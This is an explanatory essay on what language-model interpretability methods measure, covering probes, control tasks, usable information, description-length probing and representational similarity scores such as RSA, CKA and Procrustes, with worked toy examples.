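# How interpretability methods differ in what they measure: representation, alignment and access

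## What it means to measure something inside a language model

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, and nobody decides what each one is for. Researchers can still record how every internal component responds to a given prompt, and they can also alter those responses, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains.

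Interpretability researchers' findings depend a good deal on their method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three readouts to the same intermediate states of multilingual models to find out which language the models were working in, and got three different answers. A good first guess, here and in many similar disputes, is that the methods measure different things, which is more likely than that at least two of them are broken. Some methods measure what information the network's internal states carry (representation). Others measure how those states correspond to another space, such as a second network's states or the output vocabulary (alignment). Still others test whether the model uses the information or can put it into words (access).

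### Layers, activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position.

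The layers do not replace each other's work. Each one adds its output to a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention block has added its part, and where the formula leaves out some rescaling. Follow the sum back to the start, and the activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention blocks and MLPs have added since. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. So a researcher who finds the name of a city in the stream at layer 20 has not yet learned that layer 20 computed it, or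 that any later layer needs it.

The *unembedding*, at the end of the stack, is a fixed matrix that turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token, and the token's logit is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) of that vector with the final activation. A large logit for " Paris" therefore means that the final activation points strongly towards the " Paris" vector. A further step turns the logits into probabilities.

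Giving each number in an activation its own meaning mostly fails. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several kinds of thing. For the residual stream there is also a mathematical reason. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no individual entry in the vector is special.

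Researchers look for *directions*. A direction is a vector of length 1 along which some property seems to vary, and its dot product with an activation gives the amount of that property. For example, the activation (3, 4) measures 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6), although neither of its entries is zero. Whether most properties lie along straight directions is an open question. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings.

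### The parts of a measurement

Any measurement inside a model has five parts: a variable, a site, a readout or intervention, a comparison, and a statistic. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is a useful example because it specifies nearly all of them. It studies cases where a model's activations contain the right answer to a question about cause and effect, but its yes-or-no reply is wrong.

The variable in that example is the direction of causation that the evidence in the question supports. Choosing a variable also means choosing inputs on which it varies independently of related variables. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, a measurement of "sentiment" is just as much a measurement of topic. Testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability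 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues in general terms.

The site is a layer and a token position, and the choice of site can greatly change the result. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applies the same readout to every layer of a model, at the last token of the prompt, and adds up the probability on English function words such as articles and prepositions. With English as the source language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the total is 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22, and 0.03 by layer 33. Someone who looked at only one of these layers could report either almost no English in the model or almost half the probability on English, depending on the layer.

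A readout computes something from an activation without changing the run. The most common kind is a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict the variable from the activations while the model stays frozen. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses a linear readout, which is in effect a single direction. An *intervention* replaces, removes or adds to an activation during the run, and the researcher records the effect on the output.

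A measurement also needs something to compare it with. A vector of several thousand numbers will support many accurate classifiers, so a high score alone may show only that the vector is long. *Causal Tongue-Tie* compares its readout with a sham readout and a random direction, and requires both to do no better than chance. It also pairs each item with a minimally changed version that has the opposite correct answer, and requires the readout to flip as well, which rules out a readout that responds only to the wording. Interventions need baselines too, since the effect of replacing an activation depends on what replaces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that results from activation patching, in which the replacement comes from a run on another input, can vary with how the experimenter corrupts that input and with the metric.

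The statistic in *Causal Tongue-Tie* is the readout's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no probabilities on the same items. If the readout were right on 90 items in 100 and the probabilities on 60 (invented figures), the statistic would be 0.30.

Together the five parts fix what statisticians call the *estimand*, the exact quantity that a method estimates. The estimand of a probe is *decodability*, or how well a stated family of probes can predict the variable from the activations. The estimand of an intervention is a change in output. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often collect probing evidence and then describe it in causal terms, and the complaint seems fair. For example, researchers might write that a layer "controls refusal" when they have shown only that refusal is decodable from it.

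### Representation, alignment and access

*Representation* means that information about a variable is present in the activations. The definition is deliberately weak and requires nothing of the rest of the network.

*Alignment* means that the activations correspond to some other space in a stated way. The correspondence can be *geometric similarity*, where two sets of activations place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, whatever the coordinates. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes this as similarity between similarity structures. It can also be *coordinate alignment*, where the directions match, so a probe trained on one space works on the other without refitting, or *output alignment*, where an activation projected into the vocabulary points to particular tokens. Methods that do this projection are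 called lenses. The simplest lens assumes that intermediate activations share a space with the output vocabulary, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, lists this assumption as the method's main limitation.

*Access* means that the model can do something with the information. *Access for computation* means that later layers use it, so changing it changes the output. *Access for report* means that the model can state it in words when relevant. Although a report is also an output, the two are kept apart because a model can apparently have one value for reporting and another for reasoning. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes an experiment with a colour and a rule that derives a consequence from that colour. In the model Qwen2.5-3B, changing the activations within one small set of directions completely flipped the reported colour and left the consequence unchanged,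 while changing another set did the reverse. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where flipping the reported colour also flipped the consequence at a rate of 0.49.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that the representations a model can put into words are largely the ones it reasons with. It borrows the philosophical notion of access consciousness, which counts information as accessible when it is ready for use in reasoning and in the control of action and speech. This notion combines access for reasoning with access for verbal report. How far the two coincide in a given model is an empirical question, so it is safer to use a separate term for each.

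"Alignment" and "access" have other senses elsewhere in AI. Alignment usually means agreement with human goals and values, and *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) defines it that way. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) also uses "representational alignment" in connection with human values, whereas *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses the same phrase for a comparison of the geometries of two systems. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), alignment is a match between a machine's representations and a particular person's concepts. None of the definitions given earlier involves values or a person's concepts.

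Access here means a model's access to its own information. Three papers instead use the word for a person's access to the model. *Interpretability as Alignment* uses it for the ability to inspect a model's architecture, training data or parameters, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) for the ability to query the model, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) for a researcher's ability to single out an internal property or to interpret it.

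"Representation" is harder to pin down because its competing senses are so similar. Hu and colleagues count decodability as evidence that a variable is represented, and then ask separately whether the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, they allow the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, but explicitly disallow the conclusion that the model represents refusal there. Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses "encode" only when its readout has passed the tests with the twins and the controls. The same probe result could therefore be called a representation in one paper but not in another, without any disagreement about the facts.

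No single work seems to define representation, alignment and access together, though Hu and colleagues come closest. They distinguish between all the information that one could decode and the information that downstream computations pick up. They borrow this distinction from neuroscience, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Hu and colleagues also insist that every inference depends on how the measurement was made. Their scheme has no separate principle for alignment, which comes in mainly through a question about what stays the same across different implementations.

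### Two small networks

An example small enough to check by hand shows how much the three notions can differ. Let x and z be independent variables, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Networks A and B each have two units, with activations (x, z) in A and (−z, x) in B. Each network outputs twice the value of its first unit. A probe for z in network A only has to read the second unit, and the last column of the table shows the result of applying that probe, unchanged, to network B.

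| x | z | A's activation | B's activation | A's output | B's output | A's probe for z, applied to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 (right) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 (wrong) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −1 (wrong) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −2 | 2 | −1 (right) |

We can measure representation by how accurately a probe decodes z, and accuracy is 100% for both networks. A probe trained on A reads z from the second unit, and a probe trained on B reads it from the first unit with the sign reversed.

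Geometric similarity is also perfect. In both networks, the four inputs sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the same inputs are neighbours. B's square is A's rotated by a quarter turn. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a widely used similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, is therefore exactly 1.

Coordinate alignment fails completely because A's probe reads the second unit, which in B holds x. Since x is unrelated to z, the probe is right half the time, no better than chance.

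Flipping z does not change A's output, because A never uses its second unit. It changes B's output by 4, from −2 to 2 or the reverse. So z is represented equally well in the two networks, but only B has access to it for computation.

All four of these statements are true, and none implies the next. Perfect decodability in two networks does not imply perfect similarity. If A's first unit is multiplied by ten, z stays exactly as readable, but linear CKA with the original A drops to about 0.71. Perfect similarity does not imply that a probe will transfer, as A and B show. Whether a probe transfers also does not determine whether the networks use z. If B's output were twice its *second* unit, the probe would still fail, but B would now output 2x on every input, as A does, and flipping z would change neither network's output. This is the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe, in which the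 readout rotates along with the activations.

If A's activations stay the same but the output becomes twice the second unit, every probe accuracy and similarity score also stays the same, because these depend only on the activations. But flipping z now changes the output by 4 instead of 0. The activations alone can't reveal this difference, so one has to intervene or examine the weights downstream.

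The toy model cannot show the difference between output alignment and access for computation. Nothing lies between its activation and its output, so any direction that points at the output also changes it. The model also has no words, so it cannot illustrate access for report.

Rotations like the quarter turn also occur between real models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compares several ways of matching the activation spaces of different language models and finds that an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation with perhaps a reflection, is enough to preserve the geometry of meanings. Networks other than the two-unit example can also vary in what one can read from them while their behaviour stays good. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) studies vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, and the maps that researchers get by decoding each patch separately. It constructs a small attention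 model and shows that its map can match the object in the image, be uninformative, or be inverted, while the model classifies optimally in every case. The paper acknowledges that this toy model doesn't explain which of these outcomes a given real network will produce.

Some real language models may resemble network A. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studies whether Google's Gemma model takes different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. A linear readout can recover that status from the residual stream, even on prompts unlike those used to find the direction. But pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change the model's choices. This is weaker evidence than the zero in the toy, where the network provably ignores z, because the information might still affect Gemma's choices through a direction the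 probe did not find. It is also unknown whether the result extends to other models or to tasks without numerical answers.

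## Representation: what information the activations carry

A linear readout could recover from Gemma's activations whether a gain had been realised or existed only on paper, so it seems natural to say that the activations carry this information. Information theory has an exact measure of how much information activations carry, but the measure is too inclusive to be of much use here.

### Why mutual information is too weak

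Let T be a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and let R be the activation at some site. Their mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T), the entropy of T, is the average number of bits it takes to state T's value, and H(T | R) is the number it still takes once one knows the activation. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. An activation that settles the label has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated activation has 0.

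In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probing should estimate mutual information. A network computes its activations from its input, and processing data cannot add information about anything else (the data-processing inequality), so no layer can contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. A layer is also unlikely to contain less, because activations are points in a continuous space. Two different sentences will almost never land on exactly the same point, so in principle the sentence could be recovered from the point. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the raw text.

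The argument holds for any layer that gives different inputs different activations, and layers in a network with random weights usually do. If the raw text, the first layer, the last layer and an untrained network all get the same score, we can't learn from the score what the network has computed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use an intercepted coded message to illustrate the problem. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is close to useless to everyone else.

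### Information that a probe can use

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to specify who has to do the predicting. Let V be a family of predictive models, for example all linear probes. Each model f in the family takes an activation r and returns a probability for every possible label t, and the family must also allow a model to ignore the activation. Then

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f[r](t) that any f in V achieves

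I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

where ∅ means that the model sees no activation at all. The second quantity is the *V-information*, or usable information, that the activation holds about the label.

Suppose a label has two equally likely values, so that H_V(T | ∅) is 1 bit, and the best probe in the family always assigns probability 0.9 to its predicted label and is right on 90% of inputs. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits when it is right and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits when it is wrong. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the usable information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

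The amount of information measured can depend entirely on the choice of family. In the earlier two-unit network, the activation (x, z) has independent values of +1 and −1. Suppose the label is whether the two signs match, and the next layer passes on only the product xz. The table gives the information about the label, in bits.

| Activation | Mutual information | Usable by linear probes | Usable by probes that can multiply |
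|---|---|---|---|
| (x, z) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xz | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching cases sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the others. A line can put three of the four corners on the correct side, but the penalty for the fourth more than cancels the gain, so the best linear probe predicts 50% for every case. After the multiplication, a linear probe can be right every time. The network has created one bit of usable information for linear probes without creating any mutual information, and a measure of what the network has worked out should register roughly this kind of change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of total information but little that is usable.

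V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate V-information with a known margin of error, provided that the family is not too complex.

### How a linear probe works

A probing experiment on part-of-speech tagging shows the procedure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates most transformers. They ran it on the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which people have tagged each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and recorded ELMo's activation h for each word. The linear probe then computes

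softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights per tag, b has one number per tag, and the softmax turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities. With ELMo's 1,024-entry activations, that makes 46,125 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them to reduce the average of −log p(correct tag) over about 950,000 words, while ELMo itself stays frozen.

Researchers score a probe on sentences it did not train on. Hewitt and Liang report accuracy, which was 97.2% for their linear probe on ELMo's first layer. The average loss on the same sentences is more informative, because subtracting it from the entropy of the tags gives a lower bound on the usable information, though only an approximate one on a finite test set. Accuracy ignores the probe's confidence, which affects the loss. In the example with 0.531 usable bits, an equally accurate probe that always gives its favoured label a probability of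 0.99 has an average loss of 0.677 bits, so only 0.323 bits would appear to be usable.

### What the 97% could be due to

A probe's 97.2% accuracy at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's activations is weaker evidence than it seems that ELMo represents parts of speech. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can achieve this way. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

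On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP gains only 0.1 points on the real tags but memorises the random ones far better, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, then the usual way to constrain a probe, did not help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

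Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can recognise words more easily there.

The same idea works for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into a run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only from position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels at the layers studied beat this control. The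 average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control task only tests for the shortcut it imitates, so a sentiment probe that actually detects topic could still be highly selective. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which seems too strong.

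*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, that success on random labels may not come entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the paper showed the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control score on three sets of activations: 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, 71.2% on its first, and 75.7% on an untrained network. Since the probe is the same each time, the difference must come from the activations.

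Instead of comparing two accuracies, one can count how much effort a given accuracy costs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the tags in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, she sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its probabilities to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. With K possible tags and t₁ tags in the first batch, the total length is

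L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

where the sum covers all the later tags and each probability comes from the probe trained on the earlier batches. If a simple rule connects activations to tags, the probe finds it early and the rest of the message is short. Memorising an arbitrary tag for every word takes much longer.

Sending all 950,000 tags without compression takes about 5.2 million bits. With activations from ELMo's first layer, the online code is 53 times shorter than that for the real tags and only about 10 times shorter for the random ones. Description length can also distinguish the two tasks correctly when accuracy does not. On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without context, the standard MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was over 70% longer. Voita and Titov tried ten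 probe settings on this layer. Ranking the tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while ranking by description length never did.

To test whether ELMo's training mattered, researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. An MLP probe predicted parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from this network and 97.0% from ELMo's trained second layer. By accuracy alone, training appears to have taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech. An untrained network still passes on each word's identity and mixes in some of its neighbours, which is evidently enough for a strong probe. But the probe was far less selective on the untrained network, at 1.6 against 8.8 on the trained layer.

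Voita and Titov found larger gaps when they measured description length. For part-of-speech tags, the online code took 192 kilobits with ELMo's trained first layer, 294 with random layers, and 462 with the embeddings alone. The random layers used trained embeddings, so this baseline shows what training *above* the embeddings adds, and a fully random network might do worse. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter with ELMo's second layer than with the random network, but their other method of measuring description length gave a slightly shorter code for the random network.

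### Should probes be simple or powerful?

Most of these controls try to limit what the probe can learn, which Pimentel and colleagues think is a mistake. Any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations carry should use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also argue that, in information-theoretic terms, there is no difference between the two explanations Hewitt and Liang had proposed for a probe's success, that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has only learned the task.

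Their baseline removes information from the activations instead of scrambling the labels. They replace each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, then estimate how much information the context had added. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the baseline in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did so in all 11, but by at most 12%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls, so the two camps may disagree less about baselines than about probes.

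Simple probes are useful because a powerful probe can perform computations that the network has not. In the example with x and z, a probe that can multiply scores a full bit on the first layer, before the network has multiplied anything. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if the activations lose nothing about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Their MLP probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, a mistake their linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP probe had picked up "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combined them itself.

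Simple probes miss some of the information in activations. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) were the most accurate, even after tuning for selectivity. The activations held some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probe could not extract.

Those who favor simple probes and those who favor the best-performing probe are mostly estimating different quantities. If V, the family of functions a probe can use, contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, and the best probe is the right tool for estimating it. But Pimentel and colleagues have already proved the answer, which is that the activations carry as much information as the sentence. They recognize this problem and call for a formal account of how easy information is to extract. V-information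 with a restricted family and description length both provide one. For questions about what a network has computed, the case for simple probes seems stronger, provided that researchers name the family and do not treat a probe's failure as evidence that the information is absent.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes choosing a probe family by treating probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network. If the later layers could not plausibly decode a property by memorising a list of words, a probe that memorises is a bad stand-in, which is a good reason to care about selectivity. Some evidence suggests that even very nonlinear networks read their own activations linearly, but what counts as a plausible stand-in remains open. A researcher who only wants to find the layers where a property is easiest to read can use a linear probe without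 settling that question.

### What a high or a low score permits

A high score on unseen data shows that a probe of the stated family can recover the variable from that site on inputs like those tested. If the score also beats a control task and a random-weight baseline, the result is probably not due to memorised words or to the architecture alone. These results do not show that the layer computed the information, that the probe found the intended variable rather than a correlate, or that any later layer uses what the probe found.

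A low score shows only that this family of probes, with this much training data, did not find the variable at this site. The information may be there in a nonlinear form or at another token position, or the probe may have needed more examples. Mathematically, a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information but no upper bound. If a stronger probe succeeds at the same site, as in the first row of the table above, the two results together show that the information is present but not in a linearly readable form.

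*Sparse autoencoders* let a researcher look for properties without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of perhaps tens of thousands. Training penalises it for reconstructing the activation badly and for using many directions at once. Each direction is called a feature, and a person or another language model labels it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The autoencoder therefore measures how well a few directions from the list can reconstruct the activations, and the label records a correlation between one direction and a kind of text. Which label seems right also depends on the texts used for comparison. A feature labelled "legal language" is evidence that the activations encode legal language, much as a successful probe would be. Both the reconstruction and the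 label can be accurate even if no later layer uses the feature.

### Does representing something require using it?

Many philosophers and some neuroscientists would say that nothing described so far counts as representation. In *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) distinguish "representation" with a small r, which is any encoding of information, from "Representation" with a capital R, which requires the system to use that information. Their example is a face-selective region of the human visual system, from which experimenters can also decode houses and chairs. If the region's activity contributes nothing to recognising houses and chairs, it encodes them but does not Represent them.

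The weak sense is very permissive. Prince and colleagues count even the pixels of an image as small-r representation, and by that standard a photograph represents everything that can be inferred from it. Specifying the type of probe removes much of this problem, because a linear probe can't decode much from raw pixels. The strong sense is closer to what people want from an explanation. Suppose BERT, trained to judge grammar, labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and someone explains that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation fails if BERT's output doesn't depend on the part of speech of "waltzes", even if a probe can decode it accurately.

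Harding turns the strong sense into three criteria and uses probes to test each of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations bear information about the property | Train a probe whose loss on unseen inputs is below some threshold |
| Use | The system uses that information to perform its task | Make probes for the property less certain, leave probes for other properties unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse |
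| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property | Move the probes towards the true value, leave the others unchanged, and see whether the output improves |

Erasing a property from the activations shows that the model was using it only if the output changes in a way that fits the property. For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If erasing the information about number moves each to 50%, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has disturbed something else, since the verb is still singular.

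The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In the "waltzes" case, a researcher would change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether BERT assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. By contrast, if BERT did not represent part of speech at all, its activations would carry no information about it for any sentence.

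Nobody can run these tests in full, because they require changing the prediction of *every* successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, while preserving the predictions of probes for *every* other property. If the researcher overlooks one way of decoding the property, the later layers may still use it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information was unused. Disturbing an unrelated property can make unused information appear to be used. Harding uses the criteria to criticise one common method, which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats until linear probes fail. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards, and the deletion may remove other properties that share those directions.

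Harding therefore treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees, and the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) extend the stricter approach to the question of what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over its representations, and they again give a causal answer.

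Harding's information criterion is representation in the weak sense, and her use criterion is access for computation. Keeping the two separate lets researchers report a probe result without waiting for an intervention experiment.

Two models that predict brain responses about equally well can imply different things about function, as a small experiment by Prince and colleagues shows. They fitted two linear models to predict the average response of a person's face-selective brain region from the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. One model could use any weights. The other, sparse model could use only positive weights, and as few of them as possible. Both predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each model, the researchers then switched off the 1% of units in the layer that it weighted most heavily, and measured how much worse AlexNet became at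 recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage were only weakly correlated (0.149). Several of the categories most affected by switching off the sparse model's units had faces in their pictures, such as "trombone". The categories most affected for the other model included "container ship". Because the researchers damaged AlexNet and not the brain, the experiment doesn't show which model is right about the brain region.

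## Alignment between two sets of activations

The two models fitted to AlexNet predicted the same brain region about equally well but used different units. A good match between two systems can therefore mean several things, depending on the measure.

The data are always two tables, X and Y. X has one row per input and one column per unit of the first system, and Y has the same layout for the second. Each row of X must be paired with the same-numbered row of Y. The paired rows might come from one sentence in two models or in two layers of a single model, from a sentence and its translation, or from an image shown to both a network and a mouse. The columns need not correspond or even be equal in number, since the 200th unit of one network has no inherent relation to the 200th unit of another.

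Every method of comparing X and Y has to ignore some differences between them. If rotating Y doesn't change a score, the score can't detect rotations. The transformations that leave a score unchanged are its invariances, and they determine which differences it can detect.

### Comparing distances between inputs

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher records a system's activations for each of N inputs and makes an N × N table of how dissimilar they are for every pair of inputs. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains that every pair is equally dissimilar if the activations carry no information about the inputs. The researcher then makes the same table for a second system and correlates the two. With 100 images, each table provides a list of 4,950 numbers, one per pair. RSA can compare a network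 with a brain recording because neither list refers to individual units. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes this as a main advantage of working with geometry.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a set of activations doesn't change RSA, because the distances between the activations stay the same. Multiplying every activation by the same constant doesn't change it either, because the correlation stays the same. The common version uses Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the distances, so any change that preserves their order has no effect, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes. The version in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses Pearson correlation, which such changes can affect. Two papers that report "RSA" may therefore be reporting different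 quantities.

*Linear CKA* uses dot products between activations instead of distances:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖), with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

CKA first subtracts the mean from each column of X and Y. K is then the table of dot products between every pair of activations in the first system, and L is the same table for the second. ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

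*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that linear CKA also depends only on the distances between inputs, up to a common factor. Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling don't change the score, but other transformations can change it even if they preserve the order of the distances.

CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, which is why multiplying the first unit of the two-unit network A by ten lowered its CKA with the original to 0.71. The unit's contribution to every dot product becomes a hundred times larger, so the dot products depend almost entirely on x rather than z, and the score is 1,616 / (√32 × √160,016). A few extreme inputs can have a similar effect, and according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, changing the activation for even one input can strongly affect CKA.

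### Fitting a map from one space to the other

*Orthogonal Procrustes* fitting looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings X as close as possible to Y:

minimise ‖XQ − Y‖ over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I

The exact solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A smaller remaining distance gives a higher score. Rotations and reflections don't change the Procrustes score, and shifts don't change it if the data are centred first. Uniform scaling changes it unless the fit includes a scaling factor. Unlike RSA and CKA, Procrustes produces a map that can be applied to new activations.

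Both sets of activations must have the same number of dimensions, so researchers often have to project them to a common size first. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) treats the choice of size as a decision that needs separate study, not as a preprocessing detail.

Linear regression doesn't require Q to be a rotation, so the map can stretch some directions and flatten others. This makes a high score easier to get, and it means that applying an invertible linear transformation to the source activations doesn't change the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that high linear CKA implies high similarity under both Procrustes and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), but that high ridge similarity need not imply high CKA.

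### Neighbours and transferred probes

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only local geometry. For each input, one lists the k inputs with the closest activations in X and the k closest in Y, then computes the fraction that appear in both lists. If six of ten neighbours match, that input scores 0.6. The final score is the average over all inputs. It stays the same under any transformation that preserves the lists, even one that moves distant clusters much further apart. When the lists are based on cosine similarity, which compares only the angles between activations, adding the same vector to every activation can change them.

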